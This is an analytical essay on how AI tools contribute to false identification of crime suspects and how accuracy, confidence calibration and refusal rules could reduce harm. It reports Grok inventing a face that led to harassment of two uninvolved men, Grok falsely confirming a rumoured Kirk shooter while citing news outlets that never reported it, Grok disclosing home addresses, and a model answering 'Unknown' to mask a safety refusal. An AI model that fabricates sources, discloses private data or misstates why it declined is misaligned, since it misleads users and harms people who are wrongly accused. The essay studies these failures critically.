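One was Steven Grove, who owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri. He told reporters that he had never been to Minnesota, never went by "Steve" and had "20 inches of hair on my head". *False Identification of ICE Shooter as “Steve Grove” Targets Unrelated Individuals* (Hillis, 2026) reports that he and his family received threats. The other was the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*. Thousands of posts attacked him, including one that proposed finding his address, and people called for a boycott of his newspaper.

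It isn't certain how the name became attached to the face. Renée DiResta, a disinformation expert, told the publisher that people had probably run the invented face through a reverse image search, which returned the wrong name. Gizmodo also thought face searches had produced false matches. Tuquero notes that the gun shop owner resembles the man in the pictures.

But the resemblance doesn't prove that a search came first. Gizmodo also suggests that the claim may have started with the publisher, who is well known in Minneapolis. In that case, people looking for a Steve Grove could have picked the one who looked most like the picture. A record of the original search would settle the question, but none has become public.

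Grok's known role was generating the face. People requested the image, shared it as a photograph, attached a name to it and sent the threats. If DiResta is right, the name came from a search tool. Many angry people with a convincing face and a name could have done this without coordinating, although the *Star Tribune* called the episode a "coordinated online disinformation campaign".

Fact-checkers called the pictures fake the next day, and news outlets used official statements and a federal court filing to identify a different man as the agent. These corrections did little to help the gun shop owner. Meta removed his personal Facebook account and quickly denied his appeal. Hillis says this followed a wave of reports and harassment, which suggests that people falsely accusing him may have used Meta's complaint system to silence him.

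### How a rumour became a chatbot's answer

Four months earlier, on 10 September 2025, a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University. Michael Mallinson, a 77-year-old retired banker, was in Toronto. His daughter phoned to tell him that people online were calling him the killer.

The Salt Lake Tribune's *Canadian man falsely named as Charlie Kirk’s shooter on social media* (2025), a republished New York Times story, traces the rumour to an X account called Fox 11 Reno. The account impersonated a Nevada television station, apparently to draw visitors and advertising money to its own website. Mallinson seems to have resembled a man police had briefly detained. Other users repeated the claim, citing "Fox" as their source, and one post naming him received nearly 3 million views.

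Some people then asked Grok whether the claim was true. In one reply, Grok named Mallinson as the alleged suspect "based on verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News", according to NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025). None of those outlets had reported that he was a suspect. The posts that cited "Fox" may explain why Grok named Fox News, but not why it named CNN and the NYT. In other replies, Grok said that the connection was unconfirmed or discredited.

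Grok takes some of its information from posts on X. In the first hours after an attack, a rumour can make up most of what people have written about the culprit. S. Shyam Sundar, who studies AI at Penn State University, told CBS News that chatbots generate likely words and don't check facts or report from the scene. A widely repeated rumour can therefore end up in a chatbot's answer.

Repetition is poor evidence when everyone has copied the same source. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance that a named man is the killer, and that one account's claim doubles the odds. The chance rises to about 2%. If ten accounts had reached the same conclusion independently, the odds would double ten times, which multiplies them by

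2¹⁰ = 1,024

and raises the chance to about 91%. If nine of the ten had copied the first, it would still be about 2%. The ten posts might read almost identically in both cases.

CBS News found ten posts in which Grok misidentified the suspect before the authorities released his name. Thousands of posts accused Mallinson, and the rumour was spreading without Grok's help. But people who ask a chatbot whether a claim is true presumably have some doubt about it, and a false confirmation could lead them to share a claim they might otherwise not have shared. Sundar says people tend to trust a machine more than a stranger online, although he was speaking generally and hadn't measured the effect in this case.

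Google's AI Overview, a summary that appears above some search results, wrongly identified the last person to ask Kirk a question as the person of interest the FBI was looking for. News reports about the shooting mentioned both people, and the summary merged them. Google said its systems might have misinterpreted web content or missed some context. The false statement was gone by the next morning.

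Mallinson received abusive messages, reported the matter to the police and tried to remove himself from all social media, even though he used it to support people around the world who have a rare and painful form of arthritis.

A second person was wrongly accused, with no known use of a chatbot. Michaela, a 29-year-old transgender woman who gave only her first name, told AFP that some people wanted "to enact vigilante justice on me" (RNZ, 2025). She had been at home in Washington. According to TRT Balkan, she thinks her profile picture became linked to the shooting because it appeared in searches connected to another X user, who had posted about Kirk's event. Her bank transactions, phone location and roommate supported her account, but her picture kept circulating.

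### When an altered picture casts doubt on the right suspect

The day after Kirk's death, the FBI published two blurry photographs of a person of interest and asked the public for help. Users replied almost immediately with sharpened versions from Grok, ChatGPT and other tools. A Utah sheriff's office reposted one of these versions, then added that it appeared to be "an AI enhanced photo". The software had distorted the man's clothes and face.

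Another version made him look far older than the 22-year-old whom police arrested. PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter* reports that when authorities released the arrested man's mugshot, some people compared it with an altered picture and decided that police had the wrong man. DW found that an AI-generated picture of the suspect had also contributed to conspiracy claims.

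Altered pictures can also make the appeal for help less effective. Someone who knows the suspect may not recognise an invented face, and people may report a lookalike to the police. The original photographs were blurry, but they showed the man the FBI was looking for.

### Home addresses for the wrong people

In December 2025 Futurism published a test of Grok's free web version with the names of 33 people who weren't public figures. The prompts were very simple. Harrison Dupré, in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, reported these results:

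| What Grok returned | Names |
|---|---|
| A correct, current home address | 10 |
| A former home address | 7 |
| A correct work address | 4 |
| Details of other people | about 12 |

Grok flatly declined only once. The four rows already add up to 33, so either the "dozen" in the last row is approximate or the categories overlap.

Excluding work addresses, Grok gave the correct current home address for 10 of roughly 29 names, or about a third. Most of the other answers would send a visitor to a former home or to a different person's address. The test was small, and 10 correct answers out of 33 is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 17% and 47%.

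Some of the wrong answers were less misleading than they appear in the table. Grok often returned a list of people with similar names and prompted the user for more information to narrow the search. A list shows the user that the name is ambiguous, but it also exposes the addresses of several people nobody had asked about, and an angry user may pick one of them. Grok often added phone numbers, email addresses and the names of relatives, so one wrong match could affect a whole family.

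The addresses appear to come from databases that were already online. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, describes the problem as doxxing driven by data brokers. If so, the chatbot inherits the brokers' outdated and wrongly merged records, and adds its own mistakes when it combines them with social media profiles and workplace websites. A fluent summary can make these scattered records look like a single checked file.

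Harrison Dupré was not actually pursuing anyone in the test, and nobody has shown that the people attacking the two Groves a month later used a chatbot to look for addresses. But their case shows how the errors could combine. An invented face leads to a name that several men share, and a chatbot then offers addresses for some of them. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar requests in the same test, which shows that chatbots can refuse them.

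### A shared name in Twin Falls

A shooting at an In-N-Out Burger in Twin Falls, Idaho, on 1 August 2026 was followed by an altered picture and a false accusation, but the two may have been unrelated. Police named the gunman, who had killed himself. Meanwhile, a low-resolution picture of a man with a weapon was spreading on Facebook and Reddit.

Other users appear to have sharpened it with AI. One version, which an X account described as "enhanced", received more than 1.4 million views, and the New York Post published it. *Alleged images of In-N-Out gunman Chad Williams have signs of AI manipulation* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that experts who examined the picture pointed to a wavy wall and to forearms that joined the weapon unnaturally. On 3 August ABC News published a photograph of the gunman from his college, and his features didn't match the face in the viral picture.

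Strangers also harassed an active-duty member of the military who shared the gunman's name. Police said he was not involved and warned that threats against uninvolved people could lead to charges, according to East Idaho News' *Authorities combating mountain of misinformation surrounding In-N-Out shooting*. There is no public evidence that the altered picture or a chatbot led people to him, and an ordinary search for the gunman's name would have been enough to find him.

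### What AI adds to an online manhunt

Crowds were making false accusations online long before today's chatbots and image generators were available, so these tools can't be a necessary cause. Axios' *Influencers play detective* (2025) calls the 2013 online search for the Boston Marathon bombers the most infamous of many failures by amateur sleuths.

A more recent case shows that an online crowd needs little AI to accuse someone. In December 2025 a gunman killed two people at Brown University, and the university took down the web pages of a Palestinian student, Mustapha Kharbouch. His lawyers said the removal was a precaution after influencers tried to connect him to the attack. Other influencers then treated the missing pages as evidence of a cover-up. Police never named him as a suspect, but he said he received "non-stop death threats" instead of being able to grieve with his community.

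Some of his accusers cited amateur "gait analysis", which compares how people walk. In November 2025 the conservative website The Blaze reported that the gait of Shauni Kerkhoff, a former US Capitol Police officer, was a 94% match for that of the person who planted two pipe bombs in Washington in January 2021. It retracted the story after the FBI arrested somebody else.

Kerkhoff sued in April 2026. According to The Bulwark's *Lawsuit*, she alleges that the FBI acted on The Blaze's information and sent agents in tactical gear, bomb-sniffing dogs and a helicopter to her home. The publisher's lawyer told Blaze News that intelligence sources had confirmed the figure and that the suit had no merit. According to a court filing he cited, the FBI already had her under surveillance. Like the 93% in Robert Dillon's case, the figure means little unless readers know how many other people would score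 as high.

AI seems to have done little to speed up these accusations. A fake news account and its followers spread Mallinson's name widely without a chatbot, and influencers did the same with Kharbouch's. Axios argues that false claims now travel faster than in 2013 and that more influential people spread them, but it puts much of the blame on platforms that reward outrage.

A chatbot more plausibly contributes by making a rumour seem authoritative. Readers can question the motives of a stranger who posts a rumour on X, but Grok's reply about Mallinson cited three news organisations and looked like the result of a check. There are no public data on how many people believed the reply or acted on it.

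The invented picture in Minneapolis is the strongest evidence that AI made a difference. Before Grok generated an unmasked version, nobody had a full face to search with or to compare with a gun shop owner's photographs. A crowd in 2013 could misread a real photograph, but producing a realistic face for a masked man would have taken an artist's skill and time, whereas now anyone can do it with a short request.

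People might have accused somebody even without AI. After Good's death, they also circulated real photographs of other women as pictures of her. One showed a woman who had earned an honourable mention for a student poetry prize that Good won, according to an AP fact check republished by MTSU. AI may therefore affect who gets accused more than whether anyone does. It can also add to the harm afterwards, as when X users used Grok to make sexualised images of Good and of a woman they had mistaken for her.

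Crowds can also help solve a crime. In the Brown case, a Reddit user described a suspicious man and vehicle on campus, and the state's attorney general said the information "blew this case right open". The user reported an observation that police could check, whereas Kharbouch's accusers singled him out first and then looked for reasons to suspect him.

Companies mostly reacted after the harm had occurred. Perplexity, an AI search company, withdrew its bot from X after the bot made false statements about Kirk's death. Grok eventually said that it had misidentified the suspect, but X didn't respond to CBS News or NewsGuard. A correction to one user doesn't help people who saw an earlier reply. But X, unlike a crowd spreading a rumour, can find the public posts in which its chatbot named the wrong man, and could attach a correction to each.

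## What accuracy and confidence a tool should have to show

How accurate a tool needs to be depends on what people do with its answers. A face search that is right one time in ten may be worth running if a detective spends an hour checking each name, but it would be indefensible if officers arrested everyone it returned.

### How sure is sure enough?

Let p be the probability that an identification is right, B the benefit of acting on a right one and H the harm of acting on a wrong one. On average, acting does more good than harm if

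p × B > (1 − p) × H,

which rearranges to

p > H ÷ (H + B).

If the harm is 19 times the benefit, the identification must be more than 95% likely to be right, because 19 ÷ 20 = 0.95. The ratios in this table are illustrative.

| Action | Harm relative to benefit | Required probability |
|---|---|---|
| Quietly checking a lead | one ninth | over 10% |
| Arresting somebody | 19 times | over 95% |
| Accusing somebody in public | 99 times | over 99% |

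A wrong lead wastes some police time, and the innocent person may never hear about it. A wrongful arrest can make someone lose their job, as happened to Jorge Molina. Somebody posting a name online should need more certainty than the police, even though the police can lock people up. The benefit of a correct post is small, since the poster could have told the police privately, and nobody can recall the copies of a wrong one.

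The main US federal guidance also ties the accuracy a tool needs to how it is used. The *Biometric Technology Report* (2024), from the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, suggests that police might accept a different threshold when identifying a trafficking victim than when identifying a suspect. A chatbot's developer has a harder problem, because the same answer may go to one person who will check it and another who will post it unchecked.

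The formula compares acting with doing nothing, but police can usually investigate further. In the earlier example of a face search followed by a lineup, checking work records raised the share of guilty suspects from 60% to 94%, just short of 95%. A second, independent check of the same quality would raise it above 99%.

Anyone who acts on uncertain evidence is already comparing H with B. An officer who arrests people at 60% certainty accepts two wrongful arrests for every three correct ones, whether or not anybody writes the ratio down. This is a reply to the serious objection that H and B can't be put on one scale because a night in a cell and a solved burglary are different kinds of thing and happen to different people.

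People also don't need to agree on an exact ratio. If reasonable estimates of the harm of a wrongful arrest run from 5 to 50 times the benefit of a correct one, the required probability runs from 83% to 98%. A search in which 4% of returned faces are right, as in the earlier 10-million-face example, falls short of both figures.

The objection is still partly right, because the formula adds up harms without regard to who suffers them. If false matches mostly affect one group, a policy can pass the test on average while that group suffers most of the harm.

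### What a confidence figure has to mean

A user can apply such a standard only if the tool's stated confidence means what it appears to mean. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. Here are 100 invented answers from a location tool:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 (70%) | 20 points |
| 70% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 10 points |
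| 50% | 20 | 10 (50%) | 0 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps and weights each by its number of answers:

(50 × 20 + 30 × 10 + 20 × 0) ÷ 100 = 13 points.

Someone who acted only on the answers given with 90% confidence would expect to be wrong one time in ten but would be wrong three times in ten.

A tool's confidence figures can have a low calibration error and still not help users tell right answers from wrong ones. A tool that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its right and wrong answers all get the same figure. A second measure gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

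*Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) tested three versions of Qwen2-VL, a small open vision-language model, on 100 photographs of food with four possible answers each. It then repeated the test with the pictures blurred, darkened, overexposed or otherwise degraded. One version's stated confidence had a calibration error of only about 1 point, but its score for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.56, barely above chance.

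The study also measured internal confidence, the average probability the model had assigned to the words of its answer. For the same version, internal confidence scored 0.95. The largest version scored 0.98 on internal confidence but only 0.69 on stated confidence, which was close to chance in low light. Internal confidence was therefore a good warning signal that the written answer didn't convey. A developer could use it to decide when the model should abstain, but chatbot users normally see only the text.

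### Can training make stated confidence honest?

Developers can reward a model for reporting its confidence accurately. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a text model with a reward of 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. If the true chance of being right is q, the average reward is

q × (2c − c²) − (1 − q) × c² = 2qc − c²,

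which is highest when c equals q. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average by stating 60%, and only 0.20 by stating 100%.

On factual questions without pictures, the training cut the model's calibration error from 38 points to 5, while accuracy barely changed. The model stated a confidence above 70% in 88.6% of its wrong answers before training and in 3.9% afterwards.

Photographs add another source of error, since a model can misread a picture and then reason perfectly well from the mistake. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, therefore trained models to state one confidence for what they saw and another for their reasoning. The method combines the two with a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower figure. If a model is 20% sure of a street sign and 90% sure of its reasoning, the combined confidence is

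2 × 0.2 × 0.9 ÷ (0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 33%,

compared with 55% for an ordinary average. On 13 sets of questions, mostly mathematical and logical, training cut one model's average calibration error from 42 points to 10.

That result is less reassuring than it looks. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a small vision-language model before and after this training. They replaced the model's description of the picture with a substantially different one and asked for its confidence again. The confidence hardly changed in about 40% of cases before training and in 82% to 90% afterward.

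The researchers then hid some or all of the model's reasoning from it when it stated its confidence. Hiding part of the reasoning lowered confidence modestly, but hiding all of it brought confidence back up. Confidence also did not systematically fall after the model wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck". In one example, the untrained model wrote six expressions of doubt, answered wrongly and still gave its confidence as 9 out of 10.

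A model can reach a low calibration error by learning which kinds of question it usually gets right, without checking its answer to the current question. That may be good enough for a company sorting a million holiday photographs. It is much less useful to a man whose house the model picked because it misread a sign, since its stated confidence may be the same as if it had read the sign correctly.

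Yang and colleagues ran these experiments on mathematical problems with models far smaller than the leading chatbots, so the results may not carry over fully to geolocation. But *GeoContext* found the same practical problem with street photographs, where most models were highly confident in the false locations they accepted. A chatbot's stated confidence is too weak a basis for accusing anyone until a developer shows that it is reliable on photographs like the user's.

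### Answering less to be right more often

A tool that abstains when its confidence is low can make fewer mistakes, but it leaves more questions unanswered. Ferdous set a confidence cut-off at which each model answered 90% of the clean photographs, then applied the same cut-off to the degraded ones. The table shows two of the three versions under the most severe low light and glare.

| Model and photographs | Answered | Right when answered | Wrong answers as a share of all photographs |
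|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, clean | 90% | 98% | 2% |
| Smaller, low light | 48% | 88% | 6% |
| Smaller, glare | 65% | 82% | 12% |
| Larger, clean | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Larger, low light | 39% | 100% | 0% |
| Larger, glare | 44% | 100% | 0% |

On bad pictures, the larger model answered less than half the time and made no mistakes. The smaller one also answered less often but made more errors, so a cut-off that works on clean pictures can fail on poor ones. The perfect scores are based on few answers, though, and with 39 answers and no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 7%.

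Even a leading chatbot can guess most of the time when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests factual knowledge, and its main index deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one. In a snapshot from about September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort had the highest accuracy, 67%, and an index score of 43. Out of every 100 questions, it must therefore have answered about

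67 − 43 = 24

wrongly. So it guessed on about 24 of the 33 questions it couldn't answer correctly, or 73%.

About 74% of the answers the model gave were right, and there were 33 questions it didn't answer correctly. If a model with the same knowledge guessed on only 5% of those 33, it would give one or two wrong answers. It would then be right about 98% of the time it answered, which would meet a 95% standard. The test contains no photographs, so a model's guessing rate on it doesn't show how often the model would guess at the street in a photograph.

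A low guessing rate doesn't prove that a model knows much either, since a program that answered "unknown" to everything would score 0%. In the same snapshot, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

The index reflects both knowledge and guessing. A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, which sets H equal to B in the decision formula and rewards any guess with more than a 50% chance of being right. A test of tools that name suspects would have to deduct far more. Under a 95% standard, a wrong answer would lose 19 points for each point a right one earns.

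Location tools can also name a broader area instead of giving no answer. A model that can't distinguish a beach in Noordwijk from one in Scheveningen may still give a probability near 100% that the beach is in the Netherlands.

### Circles that contain the right place

A tool can show its uncertainty on a map by drawing a circle around its estimate, with a radius called the error radius. Coverage is the share of these circles that contain the true location. To set a radius with 95% coverage, a developer can run the tool on 1,000 photographs with known locations, sort the errors from smallest to largest and use the 950th as the radius.

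The result holds only for photographs like those in the test. If half the test pictures came from cities and half from the countryside, 99% coverage for the city pictures and 91% for the countryside ones would average 95%. Someone linked to a countryside picture would then face a 9% error rate, nearly twice the advertised 5%. Developers should therefore report coverage separately for different kinds of photograph, and use a larger radius where they know less.

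More coverage also requires a bigger circle. If errors follow a bell curve in both directions, the radius for 95% compared with the radius for 68% is

√(ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.32) ≈ 1.6.

Raising the confidence level from 68% to 95% would widen a phone's 100-metre circle to about 160 metres and take in 2.6 times as many homes. Guesses from photographs include many more extreme errors than a bell curve would predict, so for the system Shi and colleagues tested, the same change would multiply the radius by at least 12. A tool that shows only the smaller circle, or only its centre, leaves out most of the places where the photographer might have been.

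### How far a match should shift suspicion

A face match should change a detective's opinion of a suspect by an amount that depends on the strength of the match. *Embedding Aggregation for Forensic Facial Comparison* (2023) uses the standard measure, called the likelihood ratio:

probability of the evidence if the two pictures show the same person ÷ probability of the evidence if they show different people.

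A score that occurs in 50% of same-person comparisons and 0.005% of comparisons between strangers has a likelihood ratio of 10,000. Multiplying the odds of a same-person match before the comparison by this ratio gives the odds after it.

If a detective has only a picture, and any of a million local adults could be the culprit, the odds that a particular resident is the culprit start at about 1 to a million. A match with a likelihood ratio of 10,000 raises them to about 1 to 100, a probability of about 1%. If door records had already narrowed the suspects to ten people, the odds would start at 1 to 9, and the same match would raise the probability above 99.9%. Raising the probability from one in a million to 95% would take a likelihood ratio of about 19 million.

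The likelihood ratio for a given face score also depends on the photographs. *Calibration of score based likelihood ratio estimation* used three public image databases to test ways of converting face scores into likelihood ratios. Methods that adjusted for image quality or facial features outperformed a simple conversion of the score.

Statisticians disagree about whether experts should give likelihood ratios to other people. In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, Lund and Iyer (2017) argue that the theory behind the ratio covers how people update their own beliefs, and doesn't justify passing one expert's number to a separate decision-maker. They want experts to show how much the ratio changes under other reasonable assumptions, which would be valuable in court. But police officers who see "10,000" on a screen could easily misread it as odds of guilt of 10,000 to 1, so even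 a carefully calculated ratio needs somebody trained to explain it.

### What the standards cover

NIST's face recognition tests are free, public and independent, but they are not a certification, so a poor result doesn't keep a product off the market.

The international standard for such tests, ISO/IEC 19795-1, specifies which error rates to measure, including the false positive rate for searches, and how to record and report them (ISO 2021). ISO is revising the standard. A buyer can use it to check whether a product meets a requirement, but it does not set the requirement.

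The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG) publishes more practical guides, including some on image quality and score thresholds. According to Biometric Update's *Influential face biometrics group FISWG seeks feedback on 5 papers*, its members include more than 50 law enforcement and intelligence organisations and businesses, among them the vendors Idemia and Rank One. Vendors know the technology well, but they have an interest in rules their products can meet.

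In the talk *Building a Better Examiner*, Gieselman (2022) summarised a draft FISWG document on lessons from police searches. He warned that a chart from a NIST report doesn't represent an agency's own system, and that each agency should test its own images, procedures and staff. Strangers' scores also rise as a gallery grows, so a threshold that was strict when the system opened may become too loose.

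OSAC's *Standard Guide for Facial Comparison* (2022) covers comparisons that human examiners make by eye, for purposes ranging from leads to court testimony. According to the AAFS, a forensic science academy, the guide distinguishes three levels of rigour, from a quick assessment to a fully documented examination. This fits the principle that more serious decisions need stronger evidence. But the guide doesn't address face recognition algorithms, so an officer can't use it to interpret the score next to a face.

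Similarity scores can be hard to interpret because algorithms use different scales. In *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) ran two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through several algorithms. A recent algorithm from Idemia returned 6803.72 and a recent one from Paravision returned 0.4118, and both scores were strong matches. A 2014 algorithm from NEC returned 0.562, higher than Paravision's score, but failed to match the photographs.

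### Better ways to show a match

The simplest reform is to remove any number that looks like a probability, such as the "93% match" in Robert Dillon's case. DHS, DOJ and the White House OSTP leave that decision to agencies, which could hide scores by default, show candidates in no particular order or show the scores with a warning.

A more informative replacement would be the number of strangers likely to score as high. In Grother's example, both strong matches had scores that fewer than 1 in 2 million pairs of strangers would reach. In a gallery of 12 million faces, that still allows for up to

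12,000,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 6

strangers with such a score. "Up to six other people could match this well" is much harder to mistake for proof than "93%". It would be accurate only if the vendor had measured the error rate on similar pictures and on people like those in the gallery.

A minimum image quality would prevent some bad searches. Grother shows that comparing a tiny picture, 32 by 24 pixels, with a normal one can produce a high similarity score even when they show different people. The recommended camera angle for face recognition is within about 5 degrees of straight ahead, which few security cameras achieve. The federal guidance would allow lower quality in some urgent cases, such as identifying a trafficked child. The rule also needs a ban on AI enhancement. Otherwise, an officer could use AI to sharpen a rejected picture until it passed, even though some of its features were invented.

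When no candidate reaches the threshold, the tool should report "no reliable match" and show no faces. The federal guidance recommends this and would let police override it only in emergencies, such as a threat to someone's life. Police will lose some true leads, as British forces complained when their chiefs raised the threshold. But a list of weak resemblances takes up detectives' time and puts innocent people at risk.

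Showing several candidates instead of one makes it clear that the software hasn't identified anybody. But longer lists can lead reviewers to pick the wrong person more often, and padding a list with faces below the threshold would defeat the purpose of the threshold. Under the federal guidance, which strikes a sensible balance, the system should show all the top candidates above the threshold and, if there is only one, display a message that it may not be a true match. A chatbot guessing a location could similarly name two or three plausible towns.

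Agencies should first test the tool on images like those they will use. These tests have to be large, because a system that makes no errors in n independent searches could still have a true error rate as high as about 3 ÷ n. To show that the tool returns a stranger in fewer than 1 in 1,000 searches for people who are not in its database, an agency would need about 3,000 error-free searches. Showing this separately for six demographic groups would take about 3,000 for each group, or 18,000 in total. Repeated photographs of the same volunteers count for less because those searches are not independent.

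A small police department can't run a test of that size, so published results matter. The federal guidance calls for police to publish independent assessments "whenever possible" and to require vendors to supply results for the version they sell. Police can easily evade the first request, although agencies that don't publish are supposed to give a reason. Departments could also easily report how many of the people their searches singled out turned out to be innocent, a figure no laboratory can supply.

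All of this remains advice. The Justice Department has since archived the report, with a notice that it may be outdated.

### Do users ignore warnings?

Sceptics can point out that police systems already carry warnings. The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Facial Recognition FRS Privacy Policy* says in capital letters that a result is "not to be considered a positive identification of any subject". Jacksonville Beach had a similar rule, but its police still arrested Dillon. In Fysh and Bindemann's experiment, people followed the software's results even after being told to disregard them.

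The sceptics are largely right about general warnings. A warning that appears on every result doesn't help users tell good matches from bad ones, and neither does a tool that always reports 90% confidence. People who see the same warning every day also have little reason to keep reading it.

Changing what the tool does is more promising than adding warnings, although a warning does make it harder for an officer who ignored it to claim later that they didn't know the risk. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, volunteers who saw no verdict made fewer false matches than those who saw a wrong one. Hiding scores would also keep officers from misreading them, and returning fewer lookalikes would reduce the risk of arresting the wrong person.

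Agencies can get around these measures too by lowering thresholds, and results can reach people who never see the tool's screen. Dillon's investigator learned of the match from another force's sergeant, so even a perfect warning on the sergeant's screen might never have reached him. A tool could therefore produce a fixed report for officers to pass on, with the probe image, the number of candidates, the threshold and the likely number of lookalikes. DHS, DOJ and White House OSTP also recommend logging each search, including its settings and the quality of the probe image. A supervisor could then see whether an officer had kept lowering the threshold until the tool returned a face.

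## When an AI tool should refuse to name or locate someone

Even a tool that met the strictest accuracy standard would need a rule about when to refuse, because some correct answers are dangerous, such as the address of someone hiding from a violent partner.

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), a study of which people language models recognise, found that some models abstained when asked about little-known people, answering "unknown". Others always wrote a confident biography, even if it described somebody else.

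OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, includes an example in which a user asks for the personal mobile number of Toronto's mayor. OpenAI tells the model to decline and offer the office number instead. This applies even if the model can find the personal number.

A refusal can also look like abstention. *MMPB* (2025) describes GPT-4o answering "Unknown" when a user asked whether a person in a labelled reference picture appeared in another image. The model's explanation was that safety rules, not a lack of evidence, had stopped it. Models' accounts of their own behaviour are weak evidence, but if this one is right, the answer was misleading, because a detective could take "Unknown" to mean that the two faces weren't alike enough to tell whether they matched.

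### Why good intentions aren't enough

Most people who ask a chatbot to name a stranger probably mean no harm. They may want to return a lost phone or help catch a killer. But a wrong answer harms someone who was not in the conversation to correct it.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people ask a tool to name a stranger, that 10 of them mean harm, and that 30% of the names are wrong. The expected numbers of wrong names are

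given to people who mean harm: 10 × 0.3 = 3

given to everyone else: 990 × 0.3 = 297.

A perfect test of users' intentions would prevent only 3 of the 300 misidentifications. It would also keep 7 correct names from people who mean harm, which may well be the greater benefit. But the other 297 wrong names would still go to well-meaning users, who can set off the same harassment as malicious users by posting them.

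In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI argues that people need to understand how AI is treating them so that they can question it. A user can question a refusal, but someone whom a chatbot has wrongly identified to another person usually can't question the reply because they never see it.

### What the companies' rules cover

The large AI companies publish usage policies that tell customers what they may not do. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a record of changes to the company's terms. The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, dates from 14 August and covers Grok. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is the oldest, last modified on 17 December 2024.

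| Company | Naming people from faces | Finding addresses | Locating photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans face databases without consent and real-time identification in public | Bans distributing private information without authorisation | No specific rule |
| Anthropic | Bans collecting biometric data without permission and using face recognition to track people | Bans collecting non-public contact details without permission, and doxxing | No specific rule, but bans tracking people without consent |
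| Google | Bans using biometrics without legally required consent | Bans using personal data without legally required consent | No specific rule, but bans tracking people without consent |
| SpaceXSI | No specific rule, but bans violating privacy | Bans doxxing | No specific rule, but bans stalking |

The most obvious gap, shown in the last column, is that none of the four companies has a specific rule about working out where a photograph was taken. The rules on faces have gaps too. OpenAI's two bans don't clearly cover a user who uploads one saved picture and asks for a name, although its general ban on compromising other people's privacy might.

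Some of the rules depend on the user's intentions. Anthropic bans unmasking or locating anonymous people "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm". An amateur sleuth who believes they have found a murderer could conclude that this ban doesn't apply to them.

The companies also differ on use by police and journalists. Anthropic bars customers from using its models to "make or suggest decisions" in criminal justice, including decisions about whom to investigate, though it may agree different terms with some government customers. OpenAI allows police use that it has reviewed and approved. Anthropic exempts journalism that doesn't serve a banned purpose, and Google may make exceptions "where harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public". *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) compared the terms of five AI companies a year earlier and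 also found that they varied substantially in strictness and detail.

A usage policy mostly lets a company act against a user after misuse has occurred, and suspending an account can't undo the disclosure of an address. The Model Spec could protect people better because it governs the reply itself. It tells models to decline requests for private information "even if the information is available somewhere online", but its section on privacy contains no example involving a face or a photograph.

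### What the models reveal in practice

The evidence on names and addresses is limited. In 2023 OpenAI held back face recognition in GPT-4, which could identify public figures such as people with a Wikipedia page, according to Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous*. OpenAI later trained GPT-4o not to identify anyone, famous or not, from their voice alone, according to ConductAtlas' *Speaker Identification Refusal Mitigation*, which cites the model's system card (OpenAI's report on its risks and safeguards). In Futurism's December 2025 test, Grok gave out addresses while three other chatbots declined. The test predates SpaceXSI's current policy, so it doesn't show how Grok behaves now.

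The evidence on locations is much better. Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, tested 14 models on 1,200 photographs chosen because they contained something sensitive, such as a protest, a child or a bystander. Human annotators decided whether a model should give the exact place, only the country or city, or nothing even that specific. The researchers then simply asked the models where each picture was taken. The table shows the results for six of the models.

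| Model | Too precise | Too vague | As annotators expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.6% | 7.1% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.6% | 6.9% | 47.5% |
| o3 | 38.9% | 11.4% | 49.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 34.0% | 22.8% | 43.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.5% | 22.0% | 48.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.5% | 39.2% | 49.3% |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 met the annotators' expectations about equally often but made opposite mistakes. To compare them, let r be the harm of a too-precise answer divided by the harm of a too-vague one. Per 100 photographs, GPT-5's mistakes cost 47.6r + 7.1, and Claude's cost 11.5r + 39.2. These are equal when

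r = (39.2 − 7.1) ÷ (47.6 − 11.5) ≈ 0.9.

Claude's caution therefore did less harm overall, unless a vague answer is worse than an overly precise one. Few people would think so for a picture of a child or a protest. For ordinary holiday photographs, where an exact answer rarely hurts anybody, the comparison could easily favour GPT-5.

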